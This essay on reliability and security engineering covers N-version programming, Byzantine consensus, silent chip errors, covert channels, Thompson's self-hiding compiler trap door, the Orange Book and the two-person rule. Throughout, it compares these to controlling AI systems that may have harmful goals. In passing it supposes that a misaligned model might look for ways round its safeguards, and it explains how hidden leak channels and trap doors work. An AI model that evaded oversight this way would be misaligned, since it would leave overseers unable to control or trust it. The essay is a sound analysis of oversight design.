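The shuttle's fifth computer relied on the idea that separate programmers make different mistakes. In the general method, called N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 input in a million.

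Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not discuss the program with one another. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million more and compared their answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

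Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, including two in which eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

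The shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot a case in which three points lie on a straight line. About half the faults appeared in two or more versions. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

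Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment had tested one small problem, mostly with programmers who had less than a year's experience outside university. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works.

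*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) explains why programs written by separate teams don't fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each then fails on 1 input in 1,000, and both fail on 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate independence predicts, but still a tenth of the rate for a single program. Littlewood and Rushby therefore think that diversity helps, but that it is very difficult to say how much it helps a particular system.

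One suggestion is to make the second system so simple that it might contain no design faults. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a software-based protection system of about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one, either of which can shut down the reactor. If the first fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the second has any design fault, then the chance that design faults make both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is legitimate here because knowing whether the second system has a fault doesn't change the probability that the first will fail on a particular demand, but the engineers still have to justify the 1 in 100 figure.

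Cost used to limit N-version programming. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with it again because language models write programs cheaply. Knight and Leveson asked whether programs written by students fail independently, and the same question applies to programs written by language models. Versions from a single model could easily share more mistakes than versions from 27 people.

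### Why data centres plan for crashes

Data centres often keep several copies of important records, and the machines holding them must agree on the order of updates. Many use Paxos or Raft, protocols that tolerate crashes but not arbitrary faults and need 2f + 1 machines to survive f crashes. With three machines, an update is committed once two have stored it. Any two machines that later resume the work will include at least one that has the update, even if the third does not respond.

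A Byzantine protocol needs a fourth machine and an extra exchange of messages. *XFT*, a paper on a compromise between crash tolerance and Byzantine tolerance, attributes the latter's failure to catch on largely to this overhead (*XFT* (2015)).

The fourth machine can also reduce reliability, as in Powell's example. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* that if each machine has a 1 per cent chance of failing, three machines running Raft work correctly with probability 99.97 per cent, and four running Castro and Liskov's Byzantine protocol do so with probability 99.94 per cent. The four-machine system is less reliable because either system can fail when two machines fail, and there are twice as many possible pairs among four machines as among three.

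The Raft figure counts every failure as a crash. By the same method as before, Raft remains more reliable only if 1 − *p* is smaller than the chance that a machine fails, so *p* has to exceed 99 per cent. Frank and colleagues put silent processor errors at Google at about 0.01 per cent, compared with 4 per cent of servers that fail in ordinary ways each year. Roughly 1 failure in 400 is therefore silent, which puts *p* at about 99.75 per cent, above the threshold.

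But operators replace broken machines. If they do so within a day, the chance that a given machine is down is only about 0.01 per cent, and *p* must be about 99.99 per cent for Raft to remain more reliable than a Byzantine protocol. Fast repairs make it rare for two machines to be down at once, so wrong answers account for more of the remaining risk. On this measure, the case for a Byzantine protocol is stronger in a data centre that replaces machines quickly.

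The measure counts one wrong answer as total system failure, which is right for an aircraft but often too strict for a data centre. Lala and Harper note that banks and airline reservation systems can usually find incorrect transactions in an audit and reverse them. The ability to correct errors later is probably a better defence of crash-only protocols than the claim that computers reliably stop when they break.

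Advocates of Byzantine tolerance reply that its overhead has fallen and that arbitrary faults are common. *BFT* (Clement, Marchetti and colleagues, 2008) made this case, citing disks that return bad data, file systems with faulty recovery code, and human error. A single malfunctioning network card at Los Angeles International Airport once held up immigration for more than 12 hours.

Tests by Clement and colleagues found a weakness in the Byzantine fault-tolerant systems of the time, whose designers had tuned them to run fast when nothing was wrong. Castro and Liskov's system handled 36,350 operations a second in good conditions. When one faulty client sent requests that only one of the servers could authenticate, the rate fell to zero. The protocol still guaranteed that the servers would not give inconsistent answers, but users would have waited indefinitely for any answer. When the leading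 server delayed each request by a tenth of a second, the rate fell to 1,097. Clement and colleagues built a sturdier system, Aardvark, which kept its full 40,527 operations a second when a faulty client sent requests that were hard to authenticate. It slowed to 7,873 when a faulty client flooded the servers with large messages.

### Processors that miscalculate without stopping

Most system software relies on processors either working or stopping, according to *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021). Evidence from the past few years has weakened this crash assumption. Google found that a few of its processor cores occasionally produced wrong results without crashing or giving any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

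*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's records that about 5,000 in every million chips have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, whereas the industry expects 500 or fewer. About 1,000 of the 5,000 corrupt data silently, so the crash assumption's coverage for failures of this kind is at most about 80 per cent. Coverage for a whole server is much higher, because servers also fail for many other reasons. In tests, a typical bad chip gave a wrong output about once every 1,200 hours.

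These errors are hard to reproduce. When Google returned suspect chips to their makers for analysis, the makers found nothing wrong in 36 per cent of cases. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) explain that this is partly because a defective chip can get different results from the same instruction and inputs, depending on what else it has been doing. Their tool turns ordinary programs into tests by repeating instructions and comparing the results. They used it on more than 3,000 suspect or known-bad servers and identified 100 as defective. Only one of the 100 produced its errors when they tested instructions in isolation.

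This supports the view of SIFT's designers that nobody can list all the ways a chip might fail. But Mitra and colleagues don't recommend Byzantine protocols for ordinary data centres, because of the energy, time and hardware those protocols use. Instead of designing for a low *p*, they want to raise it with better ways to find and remove defective chips. The current value of *p* is uncertain. Google counts only the bad chips its tests have caught, so any coverage figure based on its counts is probably too high.

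## Why engineers sometimes decline to estimate a probability

Google can count the defective chips that its tests catch, but engineers who design for the worst case often have nothing similar to count, or have figures they can't rely on. They leave a probability out of a design either because it is too small to measure or because it changes in response to the defence.

### Failure rates too small to test

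SIFT's designers knew that no test could confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical shortcuts could not overcome this problem for software.

Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, and the resulting failures look random only because inputs vary unpredictably. The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of inputs, just as the chance of a breach grows with the number of machines on a network. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 on a ten-hour flight. To keep the risk for the whole flight below one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

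Butler and Finelli's target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure for each ten-hour flight, is ten times stricter than SIFT's. A single computer that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would cut the average wait to 114,000 years, and Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten. One failure is also very weak evidence of the true rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the computer meets the target, a tester would have to see no failures for about three times the average wait, because a computer that just met the target would have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, of lasting that long without one.

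Butler and Finelli extrapolated from how fast programs in an earlier experiment improved as programmers fixed the faults they found. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

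Running several versions of a program and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two particular versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If shared mistakes instead make them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate for a three-version system that was more than 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson could disprove independence only because their students' programs failed often enough. Such an experiment can detect shared faults in very reliable programs but can't rule them out.

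This reason for leaving out a probability applies only when safety demands a failure rate too low for engineers to test. A target of one failure in 10,000 hours takes about 14 months to test on one machine, or a few weeks on 20. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that engineers can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, although it accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

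This problem is worse for AI systems. A tester can run a model on a million prompts and estimate how often it misbehaves on similar prompts. But Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a capable AI system's possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish that it is safe in general. Navaie also warns against adopting aviation's one-in-a-billion target for AI, because researchers lack the accident statistics, well-defined types of failure and stable conditions needed to make such a number meaningful. This is a good reason not to rely on an estimate that an AI system is unlikely to have harmful goals. But a probability that nobody can measure may still be low, so these limits aren't evidence that harmful goals are likely.

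### Medical software that always fails

According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device regulation, IEC 62304 originally required manufacturers to assume that the probability of a software failure was "100 percent". When this international standard for developing medical software was published in 2006, its reasoning was that experts did not agree on how to determine that probability with traditional statistical methods.

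A manufacturer who applied this assumption literally to every decision would never sell anything. The assumption matters mainly because it limits what the manufacturer can count as protection. For example, the makers of a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein might believe that in any year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the software will order an overdose, and that a separate mechanical limiter would block 999 of every 1,000 overdoses. Multiplying the chance of an overdose order by the chance that the limiter fails gives a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million. Under the assumption, the makers have to replace the 1 in 10,000 figure with 1, which leaves a risk of 1 in 1,000. They can still count the limiter's full effect because they can test it.

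The 2015 amendment made the standard more explicitly risk-based. In the European text, CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the manufacturer assigns software to one of three classes by considering a worst-case scenario. Software is in class A if it can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or if external safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it is in class B if the possible injury is not serious and class C if the injury could be serious or fatal. The manufacturer can move software to a lower class by adding external safeguards, such as hardware, an independent program or a hospital procedure.

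The Johner Institute says in one article that the 2015 version deleted the 100 per cent requirement. In another, it complains that the standard still requires manufacturers to assume a probability of 1, and says they tend to overlook the explanation that this applies only to choosing the safety class. Both accounts can be true if the 2015 version kept the requirement only for that purpose. BSI's *Medical device software guidance on the application of ISO 14971* advises manufacturers to judge most software risks by the severity of the harm alone.

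The 2015 version of IEC 62304 is still current. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a plan to replace the three classes with two levels of rigour. A 2025 draft received nearly 1,500 comments, and in July 2026 the Johner Institute thought publication might not come until 2029.

The medical rule closely resembles Google DeepMind's second line of defence, in which designers assume training has failed and rely on safeguards outside the model. One difference is that a faulty pump program won't look for a way round the limiter, as a misaligned model might with its safeguards.

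### No single failure, however unlikely

Aviation regulators set a probability limit, but they don't rely on it alone. European and US rules require a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which in practice means less likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. The rules separately require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

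A part that failed once in 10 billion hours would therefore meet the numerical target but still break the single-failure rule. The designer could instead use two parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours, either of which can do the job alone. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is also one in 10 billion. Engineers can check each part's failure rate by running a hundred of them for six weeks, which should produce about one failure.

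Engineers still can't test whether the parts are independent at that level, as Butler and Finelli showed. But they can look for things the parts share. Koopman, in *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure*, gives the example of two aircraft engines supplied by one fuel pump, which makes the pump a single point of failure. Designers also need to make sure the crew notices the first failure. A pilot who knows one engine has stopped can land before the other fails.

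Koopman applies the rule strictly to software. A fault anywhere on a computer chip can affect any other part of it, so a program and a monitor that run on the same chip count as one component. The same task also should not both carry out an action and check it, because a task that gets the action wrong may well get the check wrong too. By this standard, an AI model that reviews its own work provides no independent protection.

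### Failures that designers called "not credible"

Regulators have good reason not to let designers dismiss a failure as too unlikely. Driscoll, in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, complains that designers of critical systems call a failure "not credible" when it is much more likely than their requirements allow. He estimates that a designer halfway through a 40-year career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. All the aircraft of a popular type together fly more than that within a few days. A designer who has never seen a particular failure in 5,000 hours can be 95 per cent confident only that it happens less often than about once in 1,700 hours, while the requirement may be once in a billion hours.

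Some of Driscoll's cases would have been hard to imagine beforehand. The cracked diode that made the space shuttle's four main computers disagree in 2008 behaved like a capacitor, and few safety reviewers ask what would happen if one part started behaving like another. A military system had three redundant sets of electronics in separate aluminium trays, all inside a "bullet-proof" box. A capacitor in one tray exploded, and sharp pieces of its plastic casing went through the other two trays and disabled them.

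In another case, a transmitter circuit kept sending after a controller had switched its output off. The circuit had overheated, which made it amplify so strongly that it picked up traces of its own output and boosted them again. This produced a steady, well-formed signal on a line that should have been silent.

After an engine broke up on a Qantas A380 and its fragments damaged many of the aircraft's systems, a Qantas pilot said the chance of so much going wrong was probably one in 100 million. Driscoll replies that there had been more than half a dozen similar incidents. Both may be right, because the exact combination of damage could be extremely rare even if engine fragments often cut through several systems at once. For safety, how often fragments damage several systems matters more than how often they cause that exact combination.

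Driscoll collected these stories because they were surprising, and no one has counted how often designers correctly dismissed a failure, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often designers are wrong to call a failure "not credible." They still show why a designer's sense of what is plausible is poor evidence for a failure rate of one in a billion.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

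An attacker might choose a method because an engineer has ruled it out, whereas ruling out a capacitor explosion doesn't make the explosion more likely.

Researchers discussed this difference at a 2019 seminar on security failures at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Freiling and Armknecht report their observation that a mechanism for tolerating faults doesn't affect assumption coverage, the probability that a failed part behaves as the designer assumed. Engineers can often measure things like failure rates in advance. But a security mechanism can change what attackers do. A strong one may send them to another target, and a weak one encourages them to bypass it. Someone therefore has to keep checking whether the assumptions about attackers still hold. The security researchers present also admitted that their field often assumes less than the worst case.

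Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, made the same point about a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used to assess terrorism:

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

Analysts who defended the formula said that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the threat is a terrorist or an earthquake. Brown and Cox replied that a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, can study the analyst's results. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, a terrorist who learns the ranking might avoid the top two because they are well defended and the bottom two because they are too hard, and choose the middle one, so producing the ranking would have made it wrong.

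Some of their numbers can be used to show how guarding the more likely target can shift an attack to another. An attack on port A has a 30 per cent chance of success, and an attack on port B has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can either protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. Suppose the attacker can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible.

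| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker chooses A | Expected deaths if the attacker chooses B | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 600,000 | B |
| A heavily | 30,000 | 600,000 | B |
| B heavily | 300,000 | 60,000 | A |
| Both lightly | 60,000 | 120,000 | B |

If neither port were defended, the attacker would choose port B. An analyst who treats that choice as fixed will protect B heavily and predict 60,000 deaths. But the attacker then switches to port A, and the expected number of deaths is 300,000. Protecting both ports lightly would have cut it to 120,000.

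In Brown and Cox's example, the attacker finds out beforehand whether an attack on B would succeed, but doesn't react to the defences. If the attack would succeed, the attacker goes ahead, and otherwise tries A. Protecting only B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both saves 576,000. The defender's original estimates were correct, but the attacker had better information.

Success rates from past attacks can also mislead engineers about which type of attack is more effective. In another invented example, 46 per cent of type A attacks and only 11 per cent of type B attacks have succeeded, because skilled attackers mostly chose A and unskilled ones B. Skilled attackers succeeded in half their type A attacks and 91 per cent of their few type B attacks, while unskilled attackers succeeded in 5 and 10 per cent. Type B was easier for both groups, so strengthening the defences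 against A because of its higher overall success rate could push attackers towards the method that works better.

Brown and Cox recommend listing the range of attack probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In the port example, that means protecting both ports. The worst-case assumption applies only to which port the attacker will choose. The defender still uses estimates of how likely each attack is to succeed and how many people it would kill.

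The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined six of the department's models and processes and found only those for natural disasters adequate for making decisions. Flood analysts can use decades of river records, supplement them with geological traces of older floods, and compare their predictions with what happened. Even so, their results may be uncertain by a factor of ten. For terrorism, the review found that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence was "not an adequate calculation tool", because a change in one affects the others.

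The National Research Council suggested that the department replace fixed probabilities with models in which the likelihood of an attack changes as attackers and defenders respond to each other. One agency had already adopted a cruder solution for some of its grants, halving the weight it gave to the threat of attack from 0.20 to 0.10 so that the results would depend less on its assumptions about terrorists.

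Real attackers can't switch targets as easily as the one in the port example. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that adapting usually takes them some effort or expense, and that probabilistic methods are very useful in practice once analysts allow for attackers' limited knowledge and resources. How far this second reason applies to AI depends on whether an AI system would adapt to its overseers.

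### Precautions that accumulate

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, is mainly concerned with what happens when people justify precautions without evidence of how much they help. A break-in proves that an account's password was too weak, but a password that has never been broken may also be too weak, because the break-in may not have happened yet. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, and even that doesn't refute the claim that the password is insecure. Precautions therefore accumulate, because new attacks can always justify another one but no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary.

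The resulting advice can be impossible to follow. Using a different random password of typical strength for each of 100 accounts would mean memorising as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. In a talk, Herley recalled a 2009 proposal to stop hiding passwords as people type them. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with it, but after a week and many angry replies he decided that he had probably been wrong. Herley asked why such a simple question was so hard to settle.

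Herley argues that the claim that a precaution "improves" security is no easier to refute than an absolute claim of security if its supporters won't accept a lack of visible improvement as evidence against it. His argument anticipates the objection that security comes in degrees, which a reader raised on Schneier's blog under *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016).

Engineers may have good reasons not to accept a lack of observed harm as evidence that a precaution is unnecessary, as Herley concedes. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats have the same experience as passengers on one without, unless the ship sinks. Attackers may ignore a weakness only because they have an easier way in, and would exploit the weakness if someone closed the easier route. And if an attack affects one user in a million each year, a study would have to follow millions of people for several years to detect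 any benefit from preventing it.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests treating security claims like scientific theories, which researchers improve by finding counterexamples. This works for the claim that a set of precautions is sufficient, because one successful attack disproves it. It doesn't help with Herley's problem of showing that a precaution isn't needed.

Herley's conclusion is somewhat too strong in practice, because organisations sometimes drop precautions. In 2017 NIST stopped recommending regular password changes, partly because people who had to change their passwords tended to make small, predictable alterations. Researchers could show that the rule worked badly even though they could not show that a system was secure without it.

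Anyone who assumes that an AI system has harmful goals faces Herley's problem, because good behaviour under observation can't show that the safeguards are unnecessary. Herley recommends stating in advance the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference, so that people can drop it if it doesn't. The agencies that issued guidance on AI agents in May 2026 did set their assumption to end when security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. But "mature" is vague enough that people could argue indefinitely about whether that point has come.

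Herley also points out that waste matters less when a precaution requires work only once, such as proving that an encryption method is secure. But password rules take up every user's time for as long as they apply. Human review of an AI system's actions also requires continuing work.

### Nuclear plants use both methods

Nuclear regulators estimate the probability of some accidents but require designers to assume that others will happen, however unlikely they are. For example, designers must assume that the largest pipe in a reactor's cooling system suddenly breaks in two, and show that the emergency systems can cope even if one of their components also fails.

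Engineers also add up the probabilities of many sequences of failures to estimate how often the whole plant might suffer a serious accident. Navaie notes that regulators want these estimates to include an explicit analysis of uncertainty, and that they also require several layers of defence. In the United States, operators can use the estimates to justify changes to a plant. Regulators treat a change's effect as very small if it raises the chance of damage to the reactor core by less than one in a million per year.

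Probability estimates can reveal dangers that the stipulated accidents miss. In 1975 the first major US study to make such estimates found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the break of a large pipe. Four years later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and slowly drained a reactor's cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Designers had concentrated on the largest possible leak and paid too little attention to small ones, much as cash machine designers worried about codebreakers and overlooked bank clerks.

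US nuclear regulators estimate how many burst pipes to expect in a year, but they do not do this for armed attacks. Instead, they specify a group of attackers, possibly with help from an employee, and require each plant to be able to defeat it. They use intelligence about real groups to decide what skills and weapons these attackers should have, and they send teams to stage mock assaults.

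## Programs and employees treated as hostile without evidence

US nuclear plants must plan for armed attackers who may have help from an employee. The plant hired that employee and relies on them, just as a company chooses the AI system it runs and depends on its work. The closest precedents for assuming that an AI system is hostile therefore come from organisations that had to guard against their own software and staff.

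### The malicious user

By 1970 the branch of the US Air Force that moved cargo and passengers wanted to run all its work on one mainframe. Most flights were unclassified, but a few were secret, and people without security clearance would use the same machine. An expert task force had already warned that no existing system could keep the secrets safe in these conditions, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

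The Air Force set up a panel, which included Lipner, to find a solution, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James Anderson, 1972) set out its conclusions. Until then the military had mostly cleared every user of a computer for the most secret information on it, which the panel said removed the threat from inside "by definition". This was expensive, as were separate computers for separate kinds of work. The panel thought secure shared machines might cut the cost of handling classified data by 20 to 40 per cent. So the Air Force had a financial reason to assume that users might be malicious, because a computer that was safe with malicious users would let it vet fewer people.

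The designers of commercial computers had assumed a "benign environment" in which any violation was an accident, so the controls caught mistakes but not attacks. A user who could write programs could alter the operating system and switch the controls off. The panel didn't estimate how many users might try this, because a single user could compromise the system.

Its proposed defence was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to read, change or run something against a list of what its user may do. The monitor had to meet three requirements:

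1. No program can tamper with it.
2. No program can avoid it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A widely used Honeywell operating system failed on all three. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check, and mostly ran with the hardware's memory protection suspended.

As far as the panel knew, every team of testers that had tried to break into a computer system had succeeded. It still put little faith in such tests, because a failed attempt would show only that those testers had not found a way in. It wanted proof that the design was secure and a demonstration that the finished system matched the design.

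A reference monitor can't protect against the people who write it, who might leave a trap door, a hidden way past the controls. The Anderson panel went back to vetting for this small group, though it assumed the worst about the large number of users. It wanted fully cleared people to write the security functions in a secure environment.

### Borrowed programs that might leak

A program can do harm even if its user is honest. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. A modern example is a company that uses outside software to calculate its taxes. If the software gives wrong answers, the company has those answers as evidence, but it will usually never find out if the software secretly passes the data to the software's owner.

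Lampson wanted to confine any program, so that the customer would not have to judge whether it was honest. Some leaks are easy to foresee, such as the program saving the customer's data in a file that the program's owner can read, or sending the owner a message. Others use things that nobody designed for communication. For example, the program could alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program could read the pattern from changes in the computer's speed. Lampson called these covert channels.

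The bill for using the program can also carry information. If the bill can be any of 1,024 amounts, it can carry log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, so thirteen bills would be enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key.

A program that can't call any other program can't leak data, but Lampson considered this rule impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. He proposed instead that a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or confined themselves. The operating system has to be trusted, and its developers must find and block every channel through which data could leak. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all. Blocking them could mean slowing programs down or using the disk needlessly to hide patterns in a program's activity. A customer who could accept a small leak might prefer to limit how fast data could escape.

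Web browsers and phones now routinely confine programs, and most users barely notice. But covert channels remain a problem. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks in which one program infers another's data from tiny timing differences inside the processor. Browser makers responded partly by making their clocks less precise, which is close to what Lampson had proposed.

### Why a cleared person's software may not write down

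A military computer gives each file a level, such as unclassified or secret. In the early 1970s David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research organisation MITRE, devised a mathematical model of how to protect such files. Its two main rules are:

1. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's.
2. A program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.

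The second rule, which Bell and LaPadula called the *-property (pronounced "star property"), forbids a program running at the secret level from writing to an unclassified file, even when its user has clearance and would never leak anything.

Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* explains the reason with an example. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick is loyal to Tom, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and it is a Trojan horse, a program that does its normal job while secretly doing something else. When Dick opens Tom's file, the editor copies it and gives Harry permission to read the copy. The computer allows this because the editor runs with Dick's authority.

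Now suppose Tom's file is secret, Tom and Dick have secret clearance, and Harry has none. To open the file, Dick must run the editor at the secret level. Under the second rule, any copy the editor makes must be secret or higher, so under the first rule Harry can't read it. If Dick runs the editor at the unclassified level instead, it can write files for Harry but can't open Tom's.

Sandhu notes that the second rule applies to programs, not people. A person with secret clearance may write an unclassified letter by logging in at the unclassified level. The military trusts cleared people to leave secrets out, but it has no such grounds for trusting their software. Sandhu argues that because nobody can say what an arbitrary program will do, designers must assume that information will flow wherever it can. The military therefore assumed that Dick's text editor was hostile, because it had assessed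 only Dick.

The original model treated every program as hostile. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, considered this too strict because some programs would never mix information from different levels. He revised the rule to exempt any program shown to be trustworthy. Real systems needed such exceptions because, for example, when an officer declassifies a document, a program has to move its contents to a lower level.

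*Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997), a history by Donald MacKenzie and Garrel Pottinger, identifies these trusted programs as one reason that proving a system secure was harder than it first appeared. The other was covert channels, which designers could not in practice eliminate. In Sandhu's example, a secret program claims a large amount of memory, and an unclassified program detects this when its own request for memory fails. Sandhu says such channels can carry up to several million bits a second without countermeasures.

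### A compiler that hides its own trap door

The Anderson panel also worried about compilers, the programs that turn the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. In a 1984 lecture Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could hide a trap door that no inspection of source code would find. The attack works as follows:

1. Thompson changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds code that also accepts a password of his own. The source code of the password program stays clean.
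2. The change is still visible in the compiler's source code. But the compiler is itself a program that an earlier copy of the compiler has to compile. Thompson adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new compiler, it inserts both changes.
3. He compiles this version once, then deletes both changes from the source code. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler.

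Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not write themselves, even if they check the source code. He used a compiler as his example, but pointed out that the same attack would work with any program that handles other programs, or with the hardware.

Taken literally, this would make it impossible to trust any computer. David A. Wheeler later developed a practical check that uses a second, independent compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no trap door, the final result should match it bit for bit. Thompson's trick would produce a mismatch unless the second compiler contained the same trap door. The tester therefore doesn't have to trust either compiler completely, but does have to believe that the same person hasn't corrupted both.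 The check also needs source code that specifies what the compiler should do. Nobody has an equivalent specification for a trained AI model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no person wrote.

### What happened to the certified systems

In 1983 the US Department of Defense turned the panel's ideas into a grading scheme for commercial computer systems, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. Class C2 required features such as passwords, access controls and logs. From class B1 upwards, a system also had to stop untrusted programs from writing secrets to a lower security level. Classes B2, B3 and A1 required increasingly strong evidence that the protection would work, including mathematical verification of the design for A1.

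The scheme's creators expected manufacturers to reach C2 quickly, add the features for B1 and then move up. Lipner reports that by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. His yearly figures add up to 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, counting new versions of the same product separately. Only 15 were at B2 or above.

Few customers wanted the stronger systems. The computer maker Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 system and then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it. The government also lowered its goal in 1987, when it told agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92".

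Evaluation was also a burden. Manufacturers and government evaluators argued over what the criteria meant, for instance whether they covered the channels programs use to communicate with one another. One evaluator wrote that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluators felt might be relevant. Evaluators demanded detailed design documents even for the lower evaluation classes, and companies hired people to write documents that their own developers didn't use. Lipner gives no figures for the cost or length of an evaluation.

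The rule against writing data down to a lower classification level also interfered with ordinary work. A US Navy laboratory found that a message system based on the rule was almost unusable. The rule seems to have worked better in a Pentagon data centre with a narrower task, where programmers with secret clearance built models that analysts then applied to top secret data.

Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book's criteria before publication and later worked in the software industry, concludes that it did more harm than good, although it probably encouraged manufacturers to add the basic features of C2. He adds that by the late 1990s, certified products resisted attacks no better than others. This is weak evidence about the strictest designs, because most certified products were in the lower classes and hardly anyone used the rest. It is clearer that customers would not pay for a general-purpose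 computer that treated nearly all its software as potentially hostile.

### Two officers and two keys

The US military applies a similar suspicion to people who handle nuclear weapons. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with certain critical parts and codes. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a second crew in another control centre to do the same.

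Both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. A guard who knows nothing about warheads could not serve as the second person while a technician repairs one. By that standard, a human who approves an AI system's work without being able to follow it would not count as a second person either.

The rule treats any one person as a possible wrongdoer, whatever their record. But everyone it covers has also passed an individual assessment. Under the military's Personnel Reliability Program, investigators check a candidate's background, and medical staff and commanders judge whether the candidate is fit for nuclear duty. The checks continue afterwards, and colleagues are expected to report warning signs such as heavy drinking.

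In the late 1970s the Pentagon reported removing about 5,000 of nearly 120,000 people from nuclear duty each year, or roughly 4 to 5 per cent. The reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, negligence and poor attitude. Many people who had passed the first check therefore later failed to meet the standard. Probably very few of them would have misused a weapon, though the figures do not measure this.

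A simple calculation shows why the military uses both methods. Suppose that 1 officer in 1,000 would misuse a weapon if given the chance. If the two officers in a pair are independent, the chance that both would do so is

0.001² = 1 in 1 million

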